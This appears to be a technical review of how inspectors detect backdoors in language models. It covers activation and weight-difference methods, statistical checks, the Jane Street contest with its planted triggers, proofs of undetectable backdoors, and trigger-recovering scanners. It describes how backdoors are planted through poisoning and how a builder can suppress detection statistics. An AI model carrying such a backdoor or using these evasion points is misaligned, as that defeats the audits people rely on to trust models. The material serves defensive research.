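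### Shuffled text as a baseline

An inspector can compare a text with a shuffled copy of itself instead of fitting a distribution to many texts. The copy has the same tokens, so any difference between the two must come from token order. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues did this in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), using the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts. They cut each text into blocks and shuffled them, using smaller and smaller blocks until every token moved independently.

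Shuffling changed all three measures in Llama 3 8B. The average cosine between the tokens of a text rose, so their vectors pointed in more similar directions. Intrinsic dimension, estimated from the distances to each token's nearest neighbours, peaked in the early to middle layers for both kinds of text, with a higher peak for shuffled text. Neighbourhood overlap, the share of a token's nearest neighbours that remain its neighbours in the next layer, fell around the peak in dimension and changed little elsewhere.

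A revised version of the work, *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, adds a test that keeps the word order but replaces some words with random ones. Replacing 10% of the words was enough to raise the dimension, and the rise levelled off once around 40% to 60% were replaced. Texts with a higher dimension also tended to be harder for the model to predict. A high dimension is therefore a sign of text that is incoherent or hard for the model to predict, and not necessarily of tampering.

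Whether shuffling raises or lowers the dimension depends on which tokens the inspector compares. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier work that took only the last token from each of many texts and found that shuffling lowered the dimension. They explain that tokens within one text share a subject, which keeps their dimension at around 10, while the last tokens of unrelated texts have little in common and spread over about 40 dimensions. An inspector who compared one kind of sample with a baseline made from the other would find a large difference even in a healthy model.

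They also trained a classifier to recognise malicious prompts from the intrinsic dimension at each layer of Llama 3. Its accuracy was 90% to 94% on three collections of long prompts. In one collection, the harmless texts came from a general text archive and the attacks from a separate set of jailbreaks, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the sources apart. For prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, accuracy fell to between 60% and 89%, because estimating the dimension requires many points.

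### Averaging the difference between two models

If the base model is available, the inspector can run it on the same texts and subtract its activations from the suspect's. Unlike monitoring along weight-difference directions, this can reveal something even on texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each pair of models on 10,000 ordinary texts and took the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they computed

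δⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned activation at j − base activation at j)

Averaging removes most of the difference that varies from text to text and leaves the change that fine-tuning makes regardless of the text. If the varying part has a standard deviation of s in some coordinate and is independent between texts, its average over 10,000 texts has a standard deviation of s/100.

They interpret δⱼ in three ways. The logit lens scores it against the vocabulary, as in the comparison of weights. Patchscope inserts a multiple of δⱼ into the model while it processes a prompt that repeats tokens in pairs, and records which token the model predicts next. The prompt makes the model likely to name whatever the inserted vector represents. Steering adds a multiple of δⱼ at every position while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests, using the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent.

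Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a guessing game in which they concealed a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For the cat model, "cat" was among Patchscope's top tokens, and when the model was steered, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cats. Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the type of model.

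The researchers tested whether these clues were useful by giving them to an investigating agent based on GPT-5. The agent could send prompts to both the base and the fine-tuned model, then had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. Other agents had no activation results and could only chat with the models. A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5.

| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
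|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation results did far better with a tenth of the prompts. But an agent could earn a grade of 2 by identifying only the broad aim, such as that a model had learned something about baking cakes. The false facts were much harder to recover. Chatting alone worked well for the guessing-game models, whose replies openly revealed that they were playing a game.

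The method also worked with a baseline other than the fine-tuned model's immediate parent. For five sets of false facts in two model families, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the original base model, which had not been trained to chat. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training, but the agent's grades hardly changed.

### Overfitting to uniform data

Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its training error by always representing "cakes", even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δⱼ with the base model's and left all other directions unchanged. Three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, as they should if the traces come from overfitting. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama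 models improved. The Gemma model became slightly worse, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions also made it slightly worse.

If the explanation is right, more varied training data should also weaken the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 documents about false facts reduced it considerably, and with 80,000 ordinary texts, steered answers were hardly more related to the fine-tuning than unsteered ones. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. In the Llama model, the smallest addition removed the trace almost completely but also made the training less effective at instilling the false facts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

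This makes the method less promising for finding backdoors than the agent's grades suggest. Training on a large, varied data set with a few poisoned examples is more like the mixed training than the uniform training. A backdoor that acts only on its trigger also requires little change in the model's activations on other text.

### How the training of the test model affects readability

Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a known oddity so that they can test methods for finding it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results of such tests depend on the training method. They built 61 models from two base models with about a billion parameters each. Some treated false claims about cakes as true, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever the subject was military.

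Szablewski and colleagues taught each oddity through example conversations, documents that mention it indirectly, or pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Each method had two versions, one with an equal amount of unrelated data and one without. For the OLMo models, a seventh version changed part of the data in the developers' own DPO stage, which is closer to how an oddity might arise in practice. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same oddity displayed it about equally often. Differences in readability should therefore reflect how a model learned the behaviour more than how strongly it showed it.

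They then used steering, two ways of scoring activation differences against the vocabulary, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Readability varied widely between training methods. The ranking of these methods often changed with the oddity, the base model or the inspection technique, but the version built into the original DPO stage was usually among the hardest to read. Submarine models trained on invented data were generally harder to read than those trained on existing data. Repeating the cake training with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the variation.

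Oddities were hardest to identify in models trained on another model's answers, a process called distillation. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 of these student models, each built on a different base model from its teacher's. Activation oracles led to the correct oddity in 16.3% of attempts on students, compared with 41.1% on directly trained models. For students of DPO-trained teachers, the figure was 5.6%. A possible reason is that the students were trained only on answers in the teacher's normal style, not on the artificial training data.

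Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, it clearly lowered readability in two, raised it in two and barely changed it in four. But the vocabulary scores tended to fall, which is closer to what Minder and colleagues found. Differences in how strongly the models learned the behaviour may explain part of the disagreement. Mixing had weakened the false facts in some of Minder and colleagues' models, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted training further to compensate for any weakening.

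When their scores were high enough to be meaningful, activation oracles and the logit lens generally did better on the difference between the suspect model's activations and a reference model's than on the suspect's activations alone. For the Italian-food models, oracle scores varied widely by training method when a reference was available, but were about the same for every method without one. The base models were small and the oddities harmless, so these results may not carry over to large models with dangerous behaviour. They do show that success on one easily read test model is weak evidence that a method will work on a model with an unknown history.

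### Building a missing reference model

An inspector who doesn't have the suspect's base model can try to build a substitute. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a public model that they assume to be clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, at every layer and at the last token. The substitute learns how the suspect handles ordinary text, but not a hidden behaviour that those prompts never set off. For a new prompt x, the score is

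Σ (1 − cosine between the two models' activations for x), summed over layers

One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on a different subject and none matching the trigger exactly. The Harry Potter group ranked first, with a z-score of 6.1 relative to the other groups, and the group about obsession with another fictional series had a z-score of 2.7. An inspector could guess the trigger from these two groups.

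The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. When they used a substitute that wasn't descended from the suspect model's own base, some differences also had innocent causes, since separately trained chat models refuse different requests. The method helps least with arbitrary triggers, such as the passphrases in the 2024 competition models. Haselhorst and colleagues obtained very high scores for prompts containing those passphrases, but an arbitrary string has no related subjects to lead an inspector to it.

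## Checking whether a flagged anomaly is real

An inspection usually ends with a list of candidates, such as a token with an odd row, a strong direction in a weight difference, or a group of prompts about Harry Potter. Chance and ordinary training can produce all of these without any tampering. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, which are looking for a known by-product of training, repeating the measurement with fresh draws of the baseline, correcting for the number of tests, and confirming that the reference models had similar training. Testing whether the candidate changes the model's behaviour comes last because it can take thousands of prompts.

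### By-products and fresh draws

Most flagged tokens probably have an ordinary explanation. The inspector can check whether the token is padding, a single byte or a chat-formatting marker, then check its embedding row's length, the row's distance from the mean row, and whether the model can repeat the token. If the row is just as odd in the base model, fine-tuning didn't cause it. For a direction in a weight difference, the inspector can check whether other fine-tunes of the same base model have a similar one. The inspector also needs evidence to dismiss a candidate as a by-product, because a token that looks like noise may be part of the trigger.

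Repeating a measurement with fresh data helps show whether the original score was due to chance. In a table of pure noise, the most extreme of 50,257 scores is typically about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean. If the inspector could measure that token again with independent noise, its expected score would be zero. With activations, the inspector can do this by choosing candidates on one half of the texts and testing them on the other. An embedding row is the same every time, so the inspector can redraw only the baseline, which still shows how much a p-value varies between samples. If a statistic is higher than in 97% of all random networks, a sample of 100 will typically include between one and five networks that score higher, so the rank-based p-value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06.

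### How many anomalies chance produces

If the scores of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were normally distributed, about three would lie more than four standard deviations from the mean by chance. The Bonferroni correction keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. Each token then needs a p-value below 0.05/50,257, or about one in a million, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.9. Testing every token at all 13 stages of the residual stream would raise the threshold to about 5.4. The number of tests has to include those the inspector tried and abandoned.

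The correction works even if the tests are related, but it needs accurate p-values far out in the tail. If the scores followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, about 49 tokens would exceed 4.9 by chance.

A safer method is to record the highest score in each baseline model and compare the suspect model's highest score with those scores. This is one test regardless of the number of tokens, and it requires no assumption about the tail of the score distribution. In Bulut's experiment, the token that revealed the backdoor scored well above the 4.9 limit, but every clean fine-tune also had a score above it.

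### False discovery rates and knockoffs

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary if the candidates will face further checks anyway. An inspector can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among everything flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

kth smallest p-value ≤ kq / m

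and flags the first k tokens, where q is the acceptable rate. With 50,257 tokens and q = 10%, an inspector could flag 100 tokens if the hundredth p-value was at most 0.0002, which corresponds to a z-score of about 3.7. Chance would put about ten tokens beyond that point, a tenth of the number flagged. A false alarm here means a token that fits the baseline. A padding row that doesn't fit counts as a correct discovery, although it is harmless.

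Knockoffs control the same rate without p-values. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to find which latents of a sparse autoencoder carry information about whether a film review is positive. The data were 4,096 sentences from reviews and the 512 most active of 32,768 latents at one layer of the smallest Pythia model. Latents are correlated, so one can seem informative only because it tends to be active together with another. The procedure has four steps:

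1. For each latent, generate a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same correlations with the other latents. The labels play no part in this.
2. Fit a single logistic regression to all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful ones towards zero.
3. For each latent j, compute Wⱼ, the absolute weight of the latent minus the absolute weight of its knockoff.
4. Select every latent whose Wⱼ is at least a threshold t.

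If a latent adds no information, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents at or below −t therefore estimates how many uninformative ones are at or above t. The threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of latents with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of latents with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 10%, Enkhbayar selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 can have been at or below −0.158.

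Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest don't. The conclusion about the rest doesn't follow, because a latent can fail the test for lack of data. Wⱼ was positive for 332 latents and not for the other 180. If the uninformative latents split evenly between these two groups, about 150 latents were informative, so the test probably missed some. The selected latents' statistics were on average 5.4 times the size of the others', but selecting latents by a threshold creates such a gap by itself.

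The 10% guarantee is also only approximate. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, but the latent with the third-highest statistic was inactive for 95% of the sentences, a pattern that a Gaussian variable can't reproduce. Enkhbayar also notes that the method finds associations, not causes. The method doesn't rule out by-products either. Probes on random copies of BERT could separate positive reviews from negative ones, so some latents of an untrained model would probably pass the knockoff test too.

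### Too few reference models, or the wrong ones

With only five clean fine-tunes, the rank-based p-value can't be lower than 1/6, however extreme the suspect is. A smaller p-value must come from an assumed distribution, and even then five models give a poor estimate of its mean and standard deviation. If the values are normal, the correct comparison for a z-score based on n models is

z / √(1 + 1/n)

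on Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n = 5, a z-score of 4.9 has a p-value of about 0.011 instead of one in a million. If an inspector scored all 50,257 tokens this way, each against its own five reference values, more than 500 would exceed 4.9 by chance. The Bonferroni limit would be about 54.

Comparing the reference models in pairs doesn't solve the problem. Five models form ten pairs, but pairs that share a model aren't independent. Pooling the spread over many similar tokens gives a steadier estimate, provided those tokens vary by similar amounts.

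Extra reference models help only if they were trained with the same recipe as the suspect model, including which weight matrices were changed. The best reference is an otherwise identical model trained on the same unusual phrases but with normal answers, like the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues. However, only someone who already knows the suspect model's training data can make one.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* (2026), trained a few hundred backdoored models and compared some of them with clean fine-tunes. On three general benchmarks, the differences in accuracy were mostly near zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about these models, but hard to recover the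 backdoor's trigger.

### Testing the effect on behaviour

A string that reliably produces the unwanted behaviour may not be the trigger. Hughes and colleagues added candidate strings to harmful requests and recorded how often each model complied. The candidates were a prepared list of possible triggers and 12,000 random vocabulary tokens. In most of the six models they show, the planted trigger had a high compliance rate, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. Fine-tuning had apparently made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

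Searching for a trigger by optimisation has the same weakness. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the gradient, to make a chosen output more likely. Hughes and colleagues found that GCG produced ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A score based on second derivatives, which measures how sharply a token disrupts the weights responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger in 42% of cases.

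Hughes and colleagues also point out that any capable model has countless harmless "triggers". For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make it answer in Spanish. The inspector therefore needs controls that differ from the candidate prompt in one respect at a time:

- the same prompt without the candidate;
- another string of similar length and rarity in its place;
- the candidate with different punctuation, or in another part of the prompt;
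- the unchanged prompt in the base model and in other fine-tunes.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so each version needs several replies. Suppose all five replies to the candidate show the behaviour and none of five replies to a control does. If the candidate made no difference, the five replies that show it would all be replies to the candidate with probability 1/252. With ten replies to each and the same all-or-none result, the probability is 1/184,756. An inspector who has tried 5,000 candidates needs a p-value of at most 1/100,000, so ten replies to each would be enough but five would not.

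If the candidate is a direction, the natural control is a random direction of the same length. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. They used a direction built from six general questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect backdoored behaviour. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an inspector wouldn't normally know the trigger.

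### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors that it had planted in language models. The warm-up model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, small enough to run on a single large GPU. The three main models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download all the weights, or send prompts to the large models and receive replies and activations. About 100 people entered. Jane Street's update after the contest, as *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises it, gave these results:

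| Model | Planted trigger | Hidden behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | Writes the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A Game of Life board drawn with "O" and "." | Works out the next state of the board | 3 in full |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in full |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in full |

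*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant found the first two. In the warm-up model, only the feedforward matrices differed from the base. The entrant exaggerated the difference ΔW by replacing each changed matrix with

W_base + αΔW

where α = 1 gives the warm-up model itself. At α ≈ 5 the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio, and at α = 10 it produced gibberish. This revealed the hidden behaviour before the entrant knew anything about the trigger.

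The entrant then tried prompts about other mathematical constants. A request for the digits of pi produced the golden ratio, but so did "What are the first 31415 digits banana" and some prompts about the constant e. Because so many prompts worked, the entrant doubted that any of them was the true trigger. Jane Street later explained that the backdoor was broader than intended and often responded to any mention of pi. So a backdoor can be real even if near-identical control prompts also trigger it.

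Running amplified versions of the large models would have been expensive, so the entrant examined their weight differences instead. Only attention matrices had changed. One of these reads directly from the residual stream, so its singular vectors can be projected onto tokens. The entrant found that the leading directions of layers 3, 4 and 5 in model 1 were similar, and that the top tokens in all three layers included several with "O" or ".O". The entrant gave Google's Gemini these tokens and model 1's replies to prompts built from them, and after a few rounds Gemini produced a strong hypothesis.

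The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. When the entrant sent a bare three-by-three board, model 1 listed each cell's state, its number of live neighbours and its next state, then printed the new board. It did the same for a second board, and both answers are correct. This is strong evidence because there are 512 possible boards of that size.

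Adding "Solve this:" before the first board, or sending a board drawn with "X", produced an ordinary reply. Model 2 only commented on the shape. The entrant didn't remember whether they had also tried the board on the base model, an important control, but Jane Street's answer later confirmed the finding.

### Convincing candidates that were wrong

Other entrants found effects that were repeatable but not planted. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the entrant asked model 1 for a function that checks a user's login details. Without a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), the code compared hashed passwords, which are stored in scrambled form. Some harmless system prompts made it compare plain passwords, which is less secure:

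| System prompt | Passwords in the code |
|---|---|
| None | Hashed |
| "Current year: 2025." | Plain |
| "Current year 2025." | Hashed |
| "Current year: 2026." | Hashed |
| "Current time: 12:34." | Plain |
| "Hello." | Plain |
| "bananas" | Hashed |

The model may have given nearly equal probability to two ways of writing the function, so small changes could switch its output from one to the other. This is more likely than a backdoor triggered by the year, which the first two rows alone would suggest, because "Hello." had the same effect as the year and removing a colon stopped the effect.

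The same entrant found that model 2 answered some requests for a haiku in the format of a software tool's response. The request had to be inside a particular wrapper, and "spring" and "rain" worked as subjects but "autumn" and "Paris" didn't. The effect was repeatable, but model 1 answered the "spring" prompt in the same format when the entrant tried it, so the effect wasn't specific to model 2.

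Kruger claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (March 2026) to have solved all three large models. The supposed triggers were "Current date: October 2025" for model 1, "You are Edward Earth." for model 2 and "You are The Dormant One." for model 3. Each model normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times, but complied after its trigger. For model 1, Kruger also tested six other months of 2025 and October in three other years, and none worked.

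In May, after Jane Street announced the winners, Kruger wrote that all three answers were wrong. Kruger now attributes the change in behaviour to the models' willingness to play along with a role. The investigation had recorded more than 5,000 test results. If a system prompt that wasn't a trigger had a 1% chance of turning a refusal into compliance, 5,000 attempts would give about 50 apparent triggers. Kruger's controls showed that the effect depended on the exact date, but they didn't show how often arbitrary system prompts had similar effects.

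Kruger had also seen many instances of "." and "O" when projecting model 1's weight difference onto tokens. These were the real clue, but Kruger dismissed them as common tokens in favour of "October". Models 2 and 3 could have served as a baseline, since they had the same base and probably similar training. If "." and "O" were by-products of that training, they should have been just as prominent in those models.

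Two other entrants used stricter controls and were still wrong about model 1. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, they amplified selected weight differences and saw each large model repeat one word: "ODE" for model 1, "Secret" for model 2 and "REF" for model 3. They assumed this endless repetition was the hidden behaviour and used GCG to find strings that caused it. As controls, they searched for strings that would make a model repeat another model's word, or make the base model repeat any of the three. Neither search worked as well. The same procedure also found nothing coherent in the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared with its own base.

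These controls were weaker than they look. The entrants had chosen each word because amplification made a particular model repeat it, so that model should have produced the word more easily than the others did, even if nobody had planted it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also differs from the large models in size, architecture and training. A harmless fine-tune of DeepSeek-V3 that changed the same attention matrices would have been a better reference, but expensive to train.

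The result also casts doubt on Kruger's view that amplification would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously, since these entrants amplified model 1 and got "ODE" and text in several languages. A coherent theme among the tokens didn't help them either. The leading tokens in model 1's later layers were about clean energy and the climate, which had nothing to do with the planted trigger. The entrants don't report how often random directions would produce an equally coherent theme.

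They were most confident about model 3, where amplification, prompting and the token lists all pointed to "REF". Prompts containing "REF" or "deny" made the model repeat itself until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. These loops were real and easy to reproduce, but they weren't specific to "REF". The entrant who found the Game of Life trigger saw model 3 fall into similar loops after "banana" and "(.cow.)". Removing the marker that opens the assistant's turn made the model's replies more normal.

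## What an inspection that finds nothing leaves open

Jane Street planted a backdoor in each of models 2 and 3 in its contest, but no entrant fully identified them. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no planted features. The strength of that evidence depends on the ways a test can miss such features and on how common they are.

### Why a planted feature can go unseen

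A feature may lie in weights that the inspector didn't examine. A frozen embedding table shows no change, and Bulut's weight page missed every backdoored adapter for a similar reason. Khilar's scan covers layers 0 to 8 and moves to higher layers only if none of those has changed. When fine-tuning left layers 0 to 12 untouched, Khilar recovered a trigger token from only 4 of 8 models.

Scanning more layers doesn't always help. In one model, a scan of layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it. The highest z-score in clean models was 0.9 at some places and 14.7 at others, so a noisy layer can outrank an informative one. Khilar tried dividing each score by the clean maximum for its layer, but this reduced recovery of ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. The layers with high clean scores also had the strongest signs of the trigger.

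A change can also be too weak or spread out for the statistic to detect, as when a planted pattern is below the threshold for affecting the singular values. A backdoor that leaves only a faint trace in the weights can still work well. Bulut reports that five of the seven backdoored models missed in the main test had the lowest poisoning rate, and that their pages had only one or two rows revealing the redirect. All seven backdoors still worked on at least 80% of new tasks containing the trigger.

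Comparison with a baseline can't reveal anything the baseline shares with the suspect model, such as a backdoor already in the base model. It can also miss a feature if the baseline varies too much. Khilar measured the size of the weight change at each scanned place in several clean fine-tunes. The size stayed between 96% and 105% of the median in SmolLM2-360M, but ranged from 60% to 127% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A change 20% above the median would therefore stand out in SmolLM2-360M but look normal in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

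Other features are visible but look like ordinary learned structure. One of Bulut's backdoors added a web request to the code. The word "ping" from that request appeared on 11 of 15 weight pages, but in rows scattered among unrelated tokens, and GPT-6 Astra described the change correctly only once. Filtering rules can also hide a feature. Khilar's method reports only tokens with at least three letters, so it could not report a trigger made of digits, such as the digits of pi in Jane Street's warm-up model.

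Without a trusted reference, an inspector may see a change but be unable to interpret it. In an earlier pilot by Bulut, a language model compared the weights of a backdoored fine-tune and a clean one, and picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged one model at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models. It often found the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor without finding the trigger. Khilar cites a similar finding from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and much less well on large, complex ones.

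A builder who knows which statistic an inspector will use can also suppress it, which in Khilar's tests did the backdoor no harm.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some networks, even a better statistic wouldn't help. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a builder can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Even if it trained many clean networks in the same way as a baseline, it couldn't tell the backdoored network from them. But someone with the backdoor's secret key could change the network's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

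The proofs for inspectors with full access to the weights cover two kinds of classifier, neither of which is a language model. One kind passes its input through a fixed set of random wave-shaped functions, called random Fourier features, and learns only how to combine the results. Its proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem about finding a hidden direction in noisy data. The other kind is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. Its proof assumes the same of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint direction that involves only a few coordinates. If someone found an efficient algorithm for either problem, the corresponding guarantee would no longer hold.

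Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a related result for deeper networks. It applies when the first layer is a frozen Gaussian matrix that greatly reduces the number of coordinates, the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoored and honest networks then have almost the same probability distribution, so no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

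This backdoor lets the builder find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Honest networks of this kind also have such pairs of inputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The builder's advantage is therefore knowing how to find them, and the weights needn't contain anything unusual. Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss earlier work that extends undetectable backdoors to some language models, but they consider it far from practical. That work relies on a very demanding way of scrambling programs, and even the honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits.

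### Backdoors planted through poisoned data

In these proofs, the builder controls the random numbers used in training or the weights. Most language-model backdoors in the research literature come from poisoned training examples instead. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning can't give a backdoor the same protection.

In this argument, a backdoor is a rule that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers. The attacker plants it by training a model on labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule through the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker can't plant it either.

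Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models followed the easy rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both scored about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

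Backdoors from ordinary training are thus more tractable, and Khilar presents the recovery of trigger tokens from fine-tuned weights as an example. But Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule from labelled examples, which an inspector with an unfamiliar model doesn't have. It doesn't cover discovering that a backdoor exists. Khilar cites other theoretical work that finds detection harder when the hidden behaviour is rare or the trigger resembles ordinary input.

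In another experiment, Kaneko produced the examples by automatically searching the backdoored model. For triggers of one or two strings, these examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. When a trigger required ten strings to be present, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search looked for inputs that produced the hidden response, "I HATE YOU", which an inspector usually wouldn't know.

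Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't tell how its builder made it. Kaneko's result is therefore reassuring only if they have some reason to think that any backdoor came from poisoned data.

### What a flag and a clean result are worth

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a test detects 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2.2% of clean ones. These are Bulut's rates for full fine-tunes with the main redirect backdoor. For 100,000 models, the expected results are:

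| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 2,198 | 2,283 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 97,702 | 97,717 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 85 of the 2,283 flagged models, or 3.7%, have a backdoor. A flag makes a backdoor 37 times as likely as before, which justifies investigating the model but not accusing anyone. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from 7 false alarms among 320 clean models. If it were 4.07%, Bulut's upper 95% confidence limit, about 2% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

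Of the models that pass, 15 in 97,717 have a backdoor, or about 1 in 6,500. The probability has fallen from 0.1% to 0.015%, a small change because it was low to begin with. In general, a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

which here is 0.15/0.978 ≈ 0.153. The detection rate matters most, and it applies only to the kinds of backdoor in the test. The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 2.2% and shows the probability of a backdoor after a clean result:

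| Detection rate | Starting from 1 in 1,000 | Starting from 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, main redirect | 1 in 6,500 | 13% |
| 69%, main redirect at the lowest poisoning rate | 1 in 3,100 | 24% |
| 42.5%, if half of all backdoors are of a kind the test never detects | 1 in 1,700 | 37% |
| 0%, one-character change | 1 in 980 | 51% |

The second column of probabilities is for an inspector who already has strong grounds for suspicion, perhaps because of where the model came from. Even with the best detection rate, the probability of a backdoor in this column is still 13% after an inspection finds nothing. In the last row, finding nothing slightly raises the probability of a backdoor, because the test flags some clean models but none of the backdoored ones.

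A second clean result from the same page adds little to the first, because the errors in Bulut's tests came mostly from the pages and not from chance in a single review. Bulut had GPT-6 Astra review 31 pages a second time, and all 31 verdicts were the same. Five of the seven false alarms also recurred when the review used a different statement of the fine-tuning's purpose.

When an inspection finds nothing, it may be most accurate not to call the model clean. Bulut cites another group's audit in which GPT-6 Astra could examine the models' weights and run the models. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 models with planted backdoors. Of 103 public models that the group hadn't altered, it flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102.

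### Scanners that run the model

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that runs the suspect model and tries to recover the trigger from what it writes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collect 510 continuations under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
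2. Find strings that recur in these continuations.
3. Place each string before a few ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to receive little attention from the tokens of the prompt, to make the reply more predictable, and to change it from the usual one. Keep the ten strings that best fit this pattern.
4. Flag the model if one of these strings makes its replies to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For models that write code, flag it if a string at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

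The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. The scanner also doesn't need a base model or clean fine-tunes.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 0.4% of flagged models would have one. In one clean Llama 2 model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the replies so similar that the scanner nearly flagged the model.

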